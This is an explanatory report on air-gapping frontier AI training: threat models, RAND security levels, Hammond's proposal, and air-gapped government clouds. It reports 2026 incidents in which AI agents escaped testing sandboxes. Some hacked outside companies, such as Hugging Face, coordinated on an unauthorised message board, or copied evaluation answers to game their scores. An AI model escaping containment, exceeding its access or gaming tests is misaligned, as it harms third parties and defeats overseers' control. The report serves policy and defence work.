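# Air-gapped computing for training frontier AI models

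## What an air gap is, and how the proposal to train AI behind one arose

An air gap is the absence of any connection, wired or wireless, between a computer system and outside networks. Data can still go in and out, but only through deliberate, controlled transfers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have long air-gapped their most sensitive computers, and cloud companies now run groups of air-gapped data centres for US intelligence agencies. Since 2023 some writers have proposed that developers also use air-gapped machines to train and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

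The proposal arose from two worries. The first is theft of the model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a thief could remove their safeguards. The review lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The second worry is that the model might reach outside systems during training or testing and act there in ways nobody intended.

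### What each stage of a training run uses a network for

A training run is the continuous computation, on thousands of chips, that produces or improves a model. The chips exchange partial results at every step over very fast cables inside the cluster, and no large run works without that traffic. An air gap removes the cluster's links to the outside world but leaves the connections between its chips in place. How much a developer needs the outside links depends on the stage of the work.

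Developers first collect data, mostly on the internet. They copy web pages, license books and news archives, and commission examples from human writers. They can finish all of this before training starts.

In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and adjusts its weights after each error. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a run that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats as typical of frontier development. Once the text and software are on local storage, the computation needs no outside connection. Developers still keep outside connections for convenience, so that engineers can log in remotely to restart failed machines, download software libraries, monitor the run and copy checkpoints (saved versions of the unfinished model) to remote storage.

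Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to isolate from outside networks. The model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, and many of the tasks now involve tools such as a browser or a code runner. A model that acts through tools over many steps is an agent, and developers confine its actions to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. *Import AI 436* (Clark, 2025) describes OSGym, university-built software that runs hundreds to thousands of copies of an operating system at once so that agents can practise in them. These copies can run offline unless a task requires searching the live web or downloading a new software package, in which case the developer must supply a stored substitute. RL is the stage that isolation disrupts most, and it is also the stage at which the model starts issuing commands to other computers, which makes escape a practical worry.

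Developers then use the new model internally, often well before release. Staff write code with it and let it run experiments, so it needs access to the company's code, documents and offices. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore puts development, training and internal use on one air-gapped network, which may span several data centres and even an office in San Francisco. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale that the US research institute RAND published in 2024. It denotes protection against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Within the network, the weights sit in inner "Weight Enclaves", and AI models run their experiments outside those enclaves, in confined environments.

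Pre-deployment testing covers a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. Outside testers, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), usually access the model over a network. If the model were behind an air gap, they would have to come to the site or work from a terminal inside the same boundary.

The stages also overlap. An unfinished model may write training tasks for its successor, and developers may send a model back for more RL after a poor test result. Material has to cross the boundary throughout the work, so sealing the building once at the start would not be enough.

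### Three degrees of isolation

People describe very different arrangements as "isolated" or even "air-gapped". The weakest is a software rule that blocks internet access on machines that remain connected. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers one in SageMaker, its service for training and running models. SageMaker training jobs can reach the internet by default, and AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026) warns that a malicious code library, installed by accident, could send a customer's data to a remote host. Customers can block this route by setting the parameter EnableNetworkIsolation to "True". The containers, the software packages in which the job runs, then receive no AWS credentials and cannot make outbound calls to any service, including Amazon's own storage service, S3. If the job spans several machines, its containers can exchange traffic only with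 each other.

The underlying machines are still on a network, however. SageMaker still fetches the training data from S3 and uploads the finished model there, outside the containers and with the customer's permissions. The setting therefore restricts the code inside the job, including any model being trained, but does much less against an intruder who has taken over the customer's account. AWS also lists two ready-made containers that cannot run under the setting because they need S3, including its reinforcement learning container.

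A private network with a few controlled connections goes further. Administrators decide which links lead out of it, where they lead and who may use them. In a cloud, the usual form is a virtual private cloud (VPC), an isolated section of the provider's network for one customer. A VPC gives the customer finer control than the single switch but requires more configuration, which the customer may get wrong. A customer can also use the two together. Some frontier training already takes place in such networks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer whose compute clusters run in isolated VPCs, with encryption on the stored checkpoints. Engineers must log in with hardware security tokens from computers that the company manages. This is the company's own description of its security. Unlike an air gap, this arrangement lets authorised staff reach the cluster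 over a network, so an attacker who controls an engineer's computer may be able to reach it too.

A physical air gap means that no cable, radio link or shared switch joins a system to an outside network. No change of settings can open a path; someone would have to install equipment. The radio link is easy to overlook, since a computer with its cable unplugged often still contains a Wi-Fi card. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates behind secure websites, debated the term "air gapped" in October 2022. It started from a definition, also used by the US standards institute NIST, under which the systems have no physical connection and no automated logical connection, so people move data across by hand. One proposal was to add the words "or wirelessly" (Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*).

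By that strict definition, a site that takes in files through an automatic filter has no air gap, even if the filter is its only link. Writers on AI security use the term more loosely. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats its network as air-gapped even though encrypted links join its sites over cables that an outsider might reach. Commercial usage is looser still. TechTarget, a technology publisher, recognises a "logical air gap", in which encryption and access rules separate systems on the same network. A buyer who wants a physical air gap should therefore ask for a list of every link and every transfer rather than rely on the label.

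### Terms for the boundary and the building

Most of the vocabulary comes from classified computing, where the "high side" is the protected network and the "low side" is the less protected network that material comes in from. At an air-gapped training site, the weights would stay on the high side, while public datasets and open-source software would arrive from the low side.

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. An inward diode lets datasets enter but prevents the weights from leaving by that channel, while an outward diode lets logs and results leave but prevents attacks from entering through it. A diode does not inspect the data it carries, so an inward one can also let in malicious code. Most internet software expects a reply to each message, so installers usually place a proxy computer on each side of the diode to imitate the other end of the connection.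 In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommended data diodes, together with strict partitioning, for sites that protect AI models from the most advanced states, and concluded that such sites can be built today with proven technology. That conclusion applies to sites for running finished models, which is simpler than training new ones.

A cross-domain solution is an approved device or system that inspects data and passes it between networks with different classification levels. One common type, the guard, ends the connection on one side, extracts the content, checks it against a set of rules and opens a new connection on the other side. Unlike a firewall, which mostly controls which services may communicate, a guard controls what content may pass between them. A guard can block only what its rules detect, and a rule that checks whether a file is a well-formed table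 of numbers may not distinguish test scores from part of a model's weights.

A SCIF, or Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, is a room or building that meets the US intelligence community's construction rules (ICD 705) for handling classified intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes SCIFs with thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection and zones where nobody may bring in a phone, USB drive or fitness tracker. It argues that a national AI project would need more than most SCIFs offer, starting with its own on-site servers.

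Rules about people matter as much as physical separation. SIPRNet, the US government's network for information up to the Secret level, is separate from the public internet. But Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, used her access to copy the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks began to publish in 2010.

### Samuel Hammond's proposal

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Samuel Hammond called in the magazine Politico for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. A week later the Foundation for American Innovation published his plan for it, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the US government to bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into a joint venture, where they would confidentially share their plans and agree on safety protocols. With their help, the government would build its own data centres with the highest security,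 including an air gap, perhaps under the Department of Energy. The companies would have to collaborate on safety research and use secure facilities to train and test any model that posed a safety risk. Academic researchers would get testbeds for studying the insides of large models, and the government would get a cloud platform for training models on its own sensitive data.

Most AI work would have stayed outside the air gap. Hammond proposed three tiers, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Green covered nearly all existing commercial work, which would continue undisturbed. Orange covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, whose developers would disclose their plans, accept tests and audits, and keep the weights closed. Red covered high-risk research, including training runs so large that they would be legal only in secured government data centres. Hammond did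 not give a figure for this threshold, but he suggested using the amount of computation as an easily measured proxy for capability. He added that the threshold might have to be lowered if someone discovered a more efficient way to train.

Hammond wanted the air gap for containment. He wrote that future, more powerful systems should be "unable to escape onto the open internet", and did not mention theft of the weights as a reason for isolation. He expected the largest training runs to need an air-gapped site because understanding of how AI systems go wrong was "immature at best" and would improve mainly through tests on larger models. Researchers there would push models to their limits and look for deceptiveness and power-seeking. They would also deliberately train some models to behave badly, an experiment that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had proposed and that Hammond thought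 too risky for a private company. He argued that with several billion dollars, the government could build models well beyond what companies could then afford and learn years in advance what was coming. For comparison, he put the upper estimate for the cost of training GPT-4 at $200 million and the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in today's money.

The obvious objection is that such a project might create the kind of AI its supporters fear. Hammond conceded the risk but said he would rather see a sudden leap in capability under controlled conditions, where researchers might catch a hostile AI in the act. For that to work, the isolation would have to hold even in the hardest possible case. People would also have to read what the model writes, and an air gap does nothing to stop it from persuading them. Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation does not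 explain how data would come in, how findings would go out or who would check the boundary.

The essay's precedents are the Manhattan Project, the biological laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency. It does not base its case on existing government clouds, and it names neither Microsoft's Azure nor AWS. A closer example came a year later, when Microsoft placed a model based on GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive told reporters that no major language model had previously operated fully apart from the internet, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft did this to protect the agencies' secrets, and the model had already been trained. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, likewise recommends air-gapped AI to keep users' data private. Neither case is evidence that a developer could train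 a frontier model under the same conditions.

Later writers made theft their first concern. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that China or a terrorist group could steal the weights and ignore every safeguard. He then added, as Hammond had, that a developer should first build and test a superintelligence in an air-gapped cluster. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China revived the name "Manhattan Project" for a different purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the commission urged a programme for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. Hammond later defended safety tests and disclosure for training runs above $100 million in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-Five Theses on AI*, but did not return to the air gap there.

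### The questions to settle

Hammond left the practical decisions open. Anyone who approves, builds or inspects an air-gapped training site will need to answer the following questions, and each answer will limit the possible answers to the next.

1. Which training runs need isolation, and against what: outside thieves, insiders or the model itself?
2. What do the existing air-gapped government cloud regions provide, and could a frontier training run use them?
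3. How much protection does a developer gain by cutting internet access on a network that is not air-gapped?
4. If that is too little, what must a fully air-gapped site contain?
5. How can data, code and results cross the boundary without letting an attack in or the weights out?
6. How can the developer and outside testers examine a model behind the boundary before its release?
7. How can an inspector check that the isolation holds?
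8. Is the evidence for air-gapped training strong enough to justify its cost?

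## Deciding which training runs need isolation

An air gap costs money and slows research, so a developer should be able to name the threat that justifies it. Outsiders might steal the model weights or the research secrets behind them, someone might tamper with the model or its training data, or the model itself might act on outside systems, as several models did in 2026. An air gap stops some of these threats much better than others.

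### What an air gap stops and what gets past it

A remote thief needs a way into the cluster and a way to send the weights out, and an air gap removes both. The size of the weights also helps the defender, since frontier models take up terabytes of storage, which makes theft easier to notice or prevent (RAND, 2024). If a site kept one outward link for logs and capped it at one megabit per second, sending out the 405 billion weights of Llama 3, at two bytes each, would take about 75 days. A ten-page memo on a new training method would take less than a second. Isolation therefore protects weights far better than it protects ideas, which an engineer can also remember and repeat elsewhere.

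An attacker might prefer to change a model rather than copy it, for example by planting text in the training data that teaches a hidden behaviour, altering the training code or editing a checkpoint. An air gap stops attackers from making these changes remotely once the material is inside, but it doesn't protect against material that was corrupted before it arrived. Pretraining data come mostly from the public internet, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for the developer to collect them. Staff then carry the poisoned text across the air gap themselves, because it looks like ordinary text. A compromised open-source library can get in the same way. Isolation also delays security fixes to the machines inside.

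An air gap protects most directly against a model that attacks outside computers. A model can probe a software barrier for flaws, so the barrier protects less as the model gets better at hacking. However skilled the model is, it can't hack its way through a network connection that doesn't exist. But people still read what the model writes, and they may later run its code on connected machines. Agents inside the boundary may also still be able to reach one another and the cluster's control systems.

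Insiders can defeat an air gap, whatever threat it is meant to stop. Chelsea Manning copied her files from a network that was separate from the internet. In AI, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's first Llama model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had been sharing its weights with outside researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required a break-in, which is why RAND can list them while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no confirmed theft of weights. An air gap around the training cluster would not have prevented either leak.

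An air gap also doesn't keep out compromised hardware. An isolated site still buys its chips, servers and cables from outside suppliers, and someone could alter a component in the factory. The altered component might corrupt the computation without being noticed or contain a hidden transmitter. A developer who fears a state with influence over its suppliers has to inspect equipment as well as disconnect it.

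### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much isolation a training run needs depends on who might attack it. For its 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, information security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money, time and existing access, and described a security level to match each class. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones.

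| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
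| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The last step adds the most to the attacker's budget, raising it from $10 million to $1 billion. An attacker of the fifth class can also intercept communications, place agents inside a company and use access that a state has built up over decades. At level 5, RAND called for completely isolated networks for training, research and any other work that needs direct access to the weights. It also called for physical limits on the bandwidth between machines that hold weights and the outside world, and for new hardware that would let users run a model without being able to read its weights.

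RAND did not think any developer could do this quickly. It gave five years as an example of how long the work might take, urged companies to begin at once, and expected them to need help from national security agencies. These are judgements, and so are RAND's scores for what each class of attacker can do, which are rough averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and they sometimes disagreed strongly. The scale is most useful as a shared vocabulary. A buyer can use it to ask a developer which class of attacker a site should withstand, and the answer commits the developer to a level of security.

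RAND's more optimistic finding of August 2026 is about sites that only run finished models. It does not apply to training sites, which have to accommodate many more people, tools and changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises doubts about today's data centres, so a developer that has to defend against the most capable attackers should assume that its present sites are not secure enough.

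Isolating a training run against theft also makes little sense if the finished weights are then stored somewhere easier to reach. RAND pointed out that commercial models have to be available online, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A model in training has no customers, so the developer can isolate it more completely. After release, copies run on servers that answer public requests, and a thief can try to steal the weights from those servers instead. The theft argument for an air gap is therefore strongest when the developer will keep the model internal for a long time or protects its customer-facing servers to a similar standard.

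### Why research secrets need different protection

A rival that steals training methods, rather than just one model, can build its own successors. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale from weights to methods. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, and a leak could give a competitor several years of such gains.

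These secrets are spread over code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so no single server holds them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways they might leak. The experts they consulted rated spying through people, along with weaknesses in personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An employee may also give away a method in a conference talk or over dinner without meaning any harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, which means dividing the work so that few people or machines have all of it.

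Their five levels for research secrets build on the levels for weights. A company first has to protect its models adequately, partly because the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. The two lowest levels are ordinary good practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. Level 3 adds formal classification of data, programmes to detect insider threats and divided networks. At levels 4 and 5, staff might have to pass government-standard vetting, work in shielded compartments and accept limits on their travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without a government's help.

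The office software that AI companies use suggests how far they are from the upper levels. In October 2026, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #192* that security testers had entered Anthropic's workspace on Slack, a commercial messaging service, through flaws in third-party software, and added that OpenAI also relies heavily on Slack. An air gap around Anthropic's training cluster would not have stopped the break-in, because the conversations were not on the cluster. A developer whose main fear is the loss of its methods should spend on compartments, vetting and internal communications before it spends on isolating its chips.

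### Models that attacked outside systems in 2026

In 2023, Samuel Hammond proposed an air gap for containment to guard against a future danger, which then occurred at several companies in 2026. In the largest incident, between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI acknowledged days later that its own models were behind it. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI described as "even more capable".

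OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through an internal service that was connected to the internet. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some news reports wrongly say that all 1,200 broke out.

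Estimates of the agents' activity differ as well. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as reporting "tens of thousands of automated actions", while *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives about 17,600 recovered actions. Fortune said the agents aimed to steal the answers to the test, whereas METR thought they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company, to do better on an exercise, though nobody had told them to attack it.

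Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real companies. A testing partner had mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet, according to *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), a report by the Greek technology site InfoCom. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the companies learned of the intrusion only when Anthropic told them.

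In August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems after a similar mistake in testing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a sandbox based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied evaluation answers from GitHub, a public code-hosting site. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe* lists Google among the companies that have reported autonomous hacking, but gives no details.

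A physical air gap would have kept all the agents in the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases away from their victims. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, the barrier failed because someone had misconfigured it, a mistake that isn't possible at a site with no outside cable. But a correctly configured private network might also have been enough for Anthropic and Meta, and OpenAI might have avoided the July attack by checking what its internal services could reach. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that developers should remove every route to the internet from these tests, but weaker evidence that they must move the whole cluster onto a separate physical network.

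The need for isolation also depends on what the model is being trained or tested to do. The agents at OpenAI were taking a hacking test that instructed them to attack, but they chose the wrong target. A model that is learning to summarise documents gives less cause for concern. However, OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a commentator's reconstruction, claims that OpenAI models had already created a message board during ordinary training, used it to share ways to hack and cheat, and then learned from the results. If that is right, the behaviour began in ordinary training, and isolating only the hacking tests would leave that stage unisolated.

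### How the case changes from stage to stage

Collecting data requires the internet, so isolation makes no sense at that stage. The developer can instead check the data before moving it into the isolated environment, since that is the best chance to catch any poisoning.

Pretraining is the easiest stage to isolate, since it can run without outside connections. The model only predicts text at this stage, so it has little opportunity to attack anything, and the reason for isolation is to prevent theft. Checkpoints are worth little to a thief early in the run but become more valuable as it continues, and by the end they contain most of what the developer paid for. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A developer worried only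 about its own model's behaviour can leave pretraining on an ordinary private network, but one worried about theft by a capable state cannot, because it must protect every late checkpoint as well as the final model.

The case for containment is strongest in reinforcement learning, which rewards any behavior that improves the model's score. If breaking out of the sandbox does so even once, training may reinforce it. Thousands of copies may be running at once, so staff cannot watch each of them closely. The model's abilities also change during the run, so a sandbox tested at the start may have to contain a more capable model by the end. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration.

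RL is also the stage that isolation disrupts most, but that objection is now weaker. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, saying the internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The claim comes from the company that made the change and concerns the model's access rather than the staff's, but one of the largest developers now trains its agents without live internet access.

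The case for isolating tests of dangerous capabilities is almost as strong as the case for isolating RL, and for hacking tests it may be even stronger. The tester asks the model for attacks, may have switched off its safeguards to measure what it can do, and often does not yet know how capable it is. Almost all the 2026 incidents with published details happened in tests of this kind. These tests are also shorter and more self-contained than a training run, so a developer can isolate them first and at the lowest cost.

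Internal use is a difficult stage because staff want the newest model to work on the company's code and run experiments, and each of those permissions gives it something to misuse. It may also have fewer restrictions than the version customers receive. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) quotes a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". According to Axios reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still looking for ways to contain unreleased models, and some staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only.

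Keeping a model inside the company for safety reasons could make matters worse, because the model may spend months with access to the company's most sensitive systems. If the company isolates training but not internal use, the model leaves the protected network at about the time it becomes most capable. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* avoids this by placing internal use behind the same air gap as training.

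### Which capability should trigger isolation

Few people want an air gap around every training run, so a rule needs a threshold. Hammond suggested basing it on the amount of computation, which is useful because a developer knows the figure before the run starts and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips. But computation is a poor measure of danger. Better methods keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability, and a relatively short period of RL can make a model much better at hacking without adding much to the total.

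An open letter from October 2026 bases the decision on a model's abilities instead. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, author of a standard textbook on AI. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, and InfoCom later counted 499. The signatories ask organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to "initially default to air gapping" them. Cyber-capable models are those that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The models in the 2026 incidents came from at least four companies, so this threshold would probably cover most frontier training already. The signatories seem to accept that, since they present the air gap as a starting point. They also want an international body to develop standards under which such models could safely regain some outside access.

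The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold, which it calls a "critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and develop working attacks on many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as at release, so this threshold is a natural trigger for isolating a training run.

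The July incident shows the weakness of waiting for a threshold like that. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts argued the attack was a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the critical level, where OpenAI had not yet placed any model. The rule has failed if a company learns that a model belongs behind an air gap because the model has broken into another company. Measuring the capability also takes time, and the test itself is one of the dangerous moments.

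A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before the run whether to isolate it, and by leaving a safety margin. If the previous model came close to the threshold, or if the new run is much larger or includes training on hacking tasks, the developer should isolate the run from the start and relax the restrictions only after testing. RAND's study similarly suggests that companies might apply security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet. The developer will then bear the burden of isolating a few runs that turn out not to have needed it.

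The threshold should also depend on the threat, because a single number cannot cover both theft and containment. For theft, the main factor is how much harm or advantage a stolen copy would bring, which may be high for a model that has dangerous knowledge of biology but is poor at hacking. For containment, the model's hacking ability matters most, together with its freedom to act.

Isolation may also stop being enough once models are sufficiently capable. In WBOI's radio interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, asked what would happen if a model became better at escaping the sandbox than people are at containing it. He argued that developers would then have to rely on the model wanting to do the right thing. A physical air gap postpones this situation by removing the network route that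 hacking depends on, but it cannot rule it out while people act on what the model tells them. Robinson also called for the kind of redundancy found at airports and nuclear power stations, where a single mistake does not cause a disaster. An air gap suits that approach well as one layer among several.

### Overhead and slower research

The best-known practical objection comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Fortune in October 2026 that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean stationing research teams inside them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. He considered the overhead enormous and doubted that the security benefit would justify it for a company that did this alone. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported his remarks in *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026).

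Adler is right about a strict air gap around a single building. Researchers start jobs, look at the results and change their plans many times a day, so they would have to work in that building, and few of them would move to Iowa to do it. A wider boundary, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, would make it easier to keep staff, because they could work from a secure room in a distant office. They would still lose their usual laptops, outside websites and the freedom to work from home, and the links between sites would give an attacker more to attack.

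In a September post that UNN also reports, an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments in which models learn. Under an air gap, people have to request, inspect and carry in each new tool or dataset. This problem remains even if the researchers work inside the air-gapped facility, and it is worst for RL, the stage where containment matters most.

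OpenAI gave a partial answer the following month, when it removed live internet access from its frontier models during training but left its researchers where they were. This addresses the model's behaviour with a fraction of the burden Adler described, but it does much less against a thief who takes over an engineer's account. UNN notes that nobody yet knows how well models trained this way will compare with models that learned on the open internet. A developer worried only about a model escaping may find this approach sufficient, but one that expects a top-priority operation by a capable state will have to accept most of the burden Adler described.

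Weak isolation can also delay training. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. A developer should compare the constant burden of isolation with the occasional burden of these pauses, investigations and damage to other companies. No one has published such a comparison, and the result would depend on how often escapes happen and how serious they are.

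### Losing ground to rivals

Adler's doubt applied to a company acting alone, which would risk falling behind its competitors. The estimate in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives a rough sense of the disadvantage. If better methods halve the necessary computation every eight months, a developer four months behind needs about 40 per cent more computation to match its rival. Companies already spend enormous sums on chips, so few would accept that extra expense voluntarily. A cautious developer might also lose its influence over the field to a less cautious one, which would leave the world no safer.

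A developer that moves quickly on a poorly protected network may gain little from its lead, because competitors can steal its research. This argument for isolation is strongest when the competitors are foreign states, which have the means to steal weights and methods. It is weaker between American companies, because they compete mainly by hiring each other's staff and reading each other's publications, which an air gap doesn't prevent.

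Coordination is the more general answer, because rivals that accept the same restriction at the same time lose little relative to one another. Something like this happened in October 2026, although apparently without an agreement. Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). Both companies had recently had to explain why their models had attacked strangers, which gave them similar reasons to act. But cutting models off from the web is less burdensome than moving research behind a physical air gap, so their willingness to do the first is little evidence that they would do the second. It is no evidence of what developers elsewhere would do. A government could impose the same requirement on all developers in its own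 country, but covering developers in other countries would require an international agreement and a way to verify compliance.

### Concentration of power

Some people accept that isolation would work but object that a closed site with vetted staff, strict compartments and state protection puts a very powerful technology in the hands of a small group. Most employees would see only their own part of the work, and people outside would know little about what the group had built or what it was using the model for. An air gap also cannot stop the people in charge of it from misusing the model. The strictest levels of protection make this concentration of power worse, because they may require help from the national security agencies, which would then have a say in the project.

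The July incident shows how the objection could apply in practice. Hugging Face found intruders in its systems and reported them, which is how the public learned about the behaviour of OpenAI's models. If an isolated model behaved the same way, there would be no outside victim to raise the alarm. Isolation is meant to prevent outside harm, but it also means the developer could keep the evidence to itself. Researchers elsewhere would then learn nothing from it, and the company's managers might be tempted to treat a serious warning as an internal technical problem.

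Several competing companies could each train behind their own air gap, however, so isolation does not require a single project. Hammond wanted to bring the leading companies into a joint venture, which would concentrate control more than the air gap would. An isolated run does not have to be secret either, since a developer can announce it, publish the size of the cluster and admit outside inspectors without opening a network link.

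To preserve some of this openness, the open letter's signatories ask that developers report every security incident involving a containment failure to an international body, which would eventually publish the reports. For isolated sites, the duty would have to cover failed escape attempts as well as successful ones, since with a good air gap there should be many failed attempts and almost no successful ones. It would also need people inside the boundary who do not work for the developer and are free to report what they see.

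## What the air-gapped government cloud regions provide

Cloud companies have run air-gapped data centres for the US government since 2014. These are the nearest working examples of the sites that Hammond and later writers proposed, and they show that a company can operate a large computing service for years without an internet connection. They do not prove that a developer could train a frontier model the same way, because the companies built them to store and process government secrets, and a frontier training run has different needs.

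### The regions and the contracts behind them

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company runs as one separate unit of service. In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract with AWS, called C2S, for commercial cloud services that all the intelligence agencies could use, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). The contract led to AWS's Top Secret-East region, which opened in 2014. AWS calls it the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.

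| Region | Opened | Highest classification |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East | 2014 | Top Secret |
| AWS Secret, now Secret-East | November 2017 | Secret |
| Azure Government Secret | Pentagon authorisation in late 2019 | Secret |
| Azure Government Top Secret | August 2021 | Top Secret |
| AWS Top Secret-West | 2021 | Top Secret |
| AWS Secret-West | 2025 | Secret |

Press reports have gotten some of these details wrong. AWSInsider (2017) reported that the 2017 region could hold Top Secret material, but AWS says its limit is Secret. The error probably came from AWS's claim that its regions together now covered every classification level. Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025) describes a launch, but when it appeared in June, AWS had only announced the region, Secret-West. AWS reported the launch at its re:Invent conference that December.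 The US Army's chief information officer had welcomed the new region as a backup site.

Microsoft's Top Secret service became generally available on 16 August 2021, with more than one region and over 60 services, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft touts top secret cloud as 'generally available'* (2021). Google instead sells Google Distributed Cloud, racks of Google hardware and software that a customer can install in its own building and run with no link back to Google. The US government authorised the product for Secret and Top Secret work in 2024. Oracle runs isolated regions, which it calls National Security Regions, for classified work.

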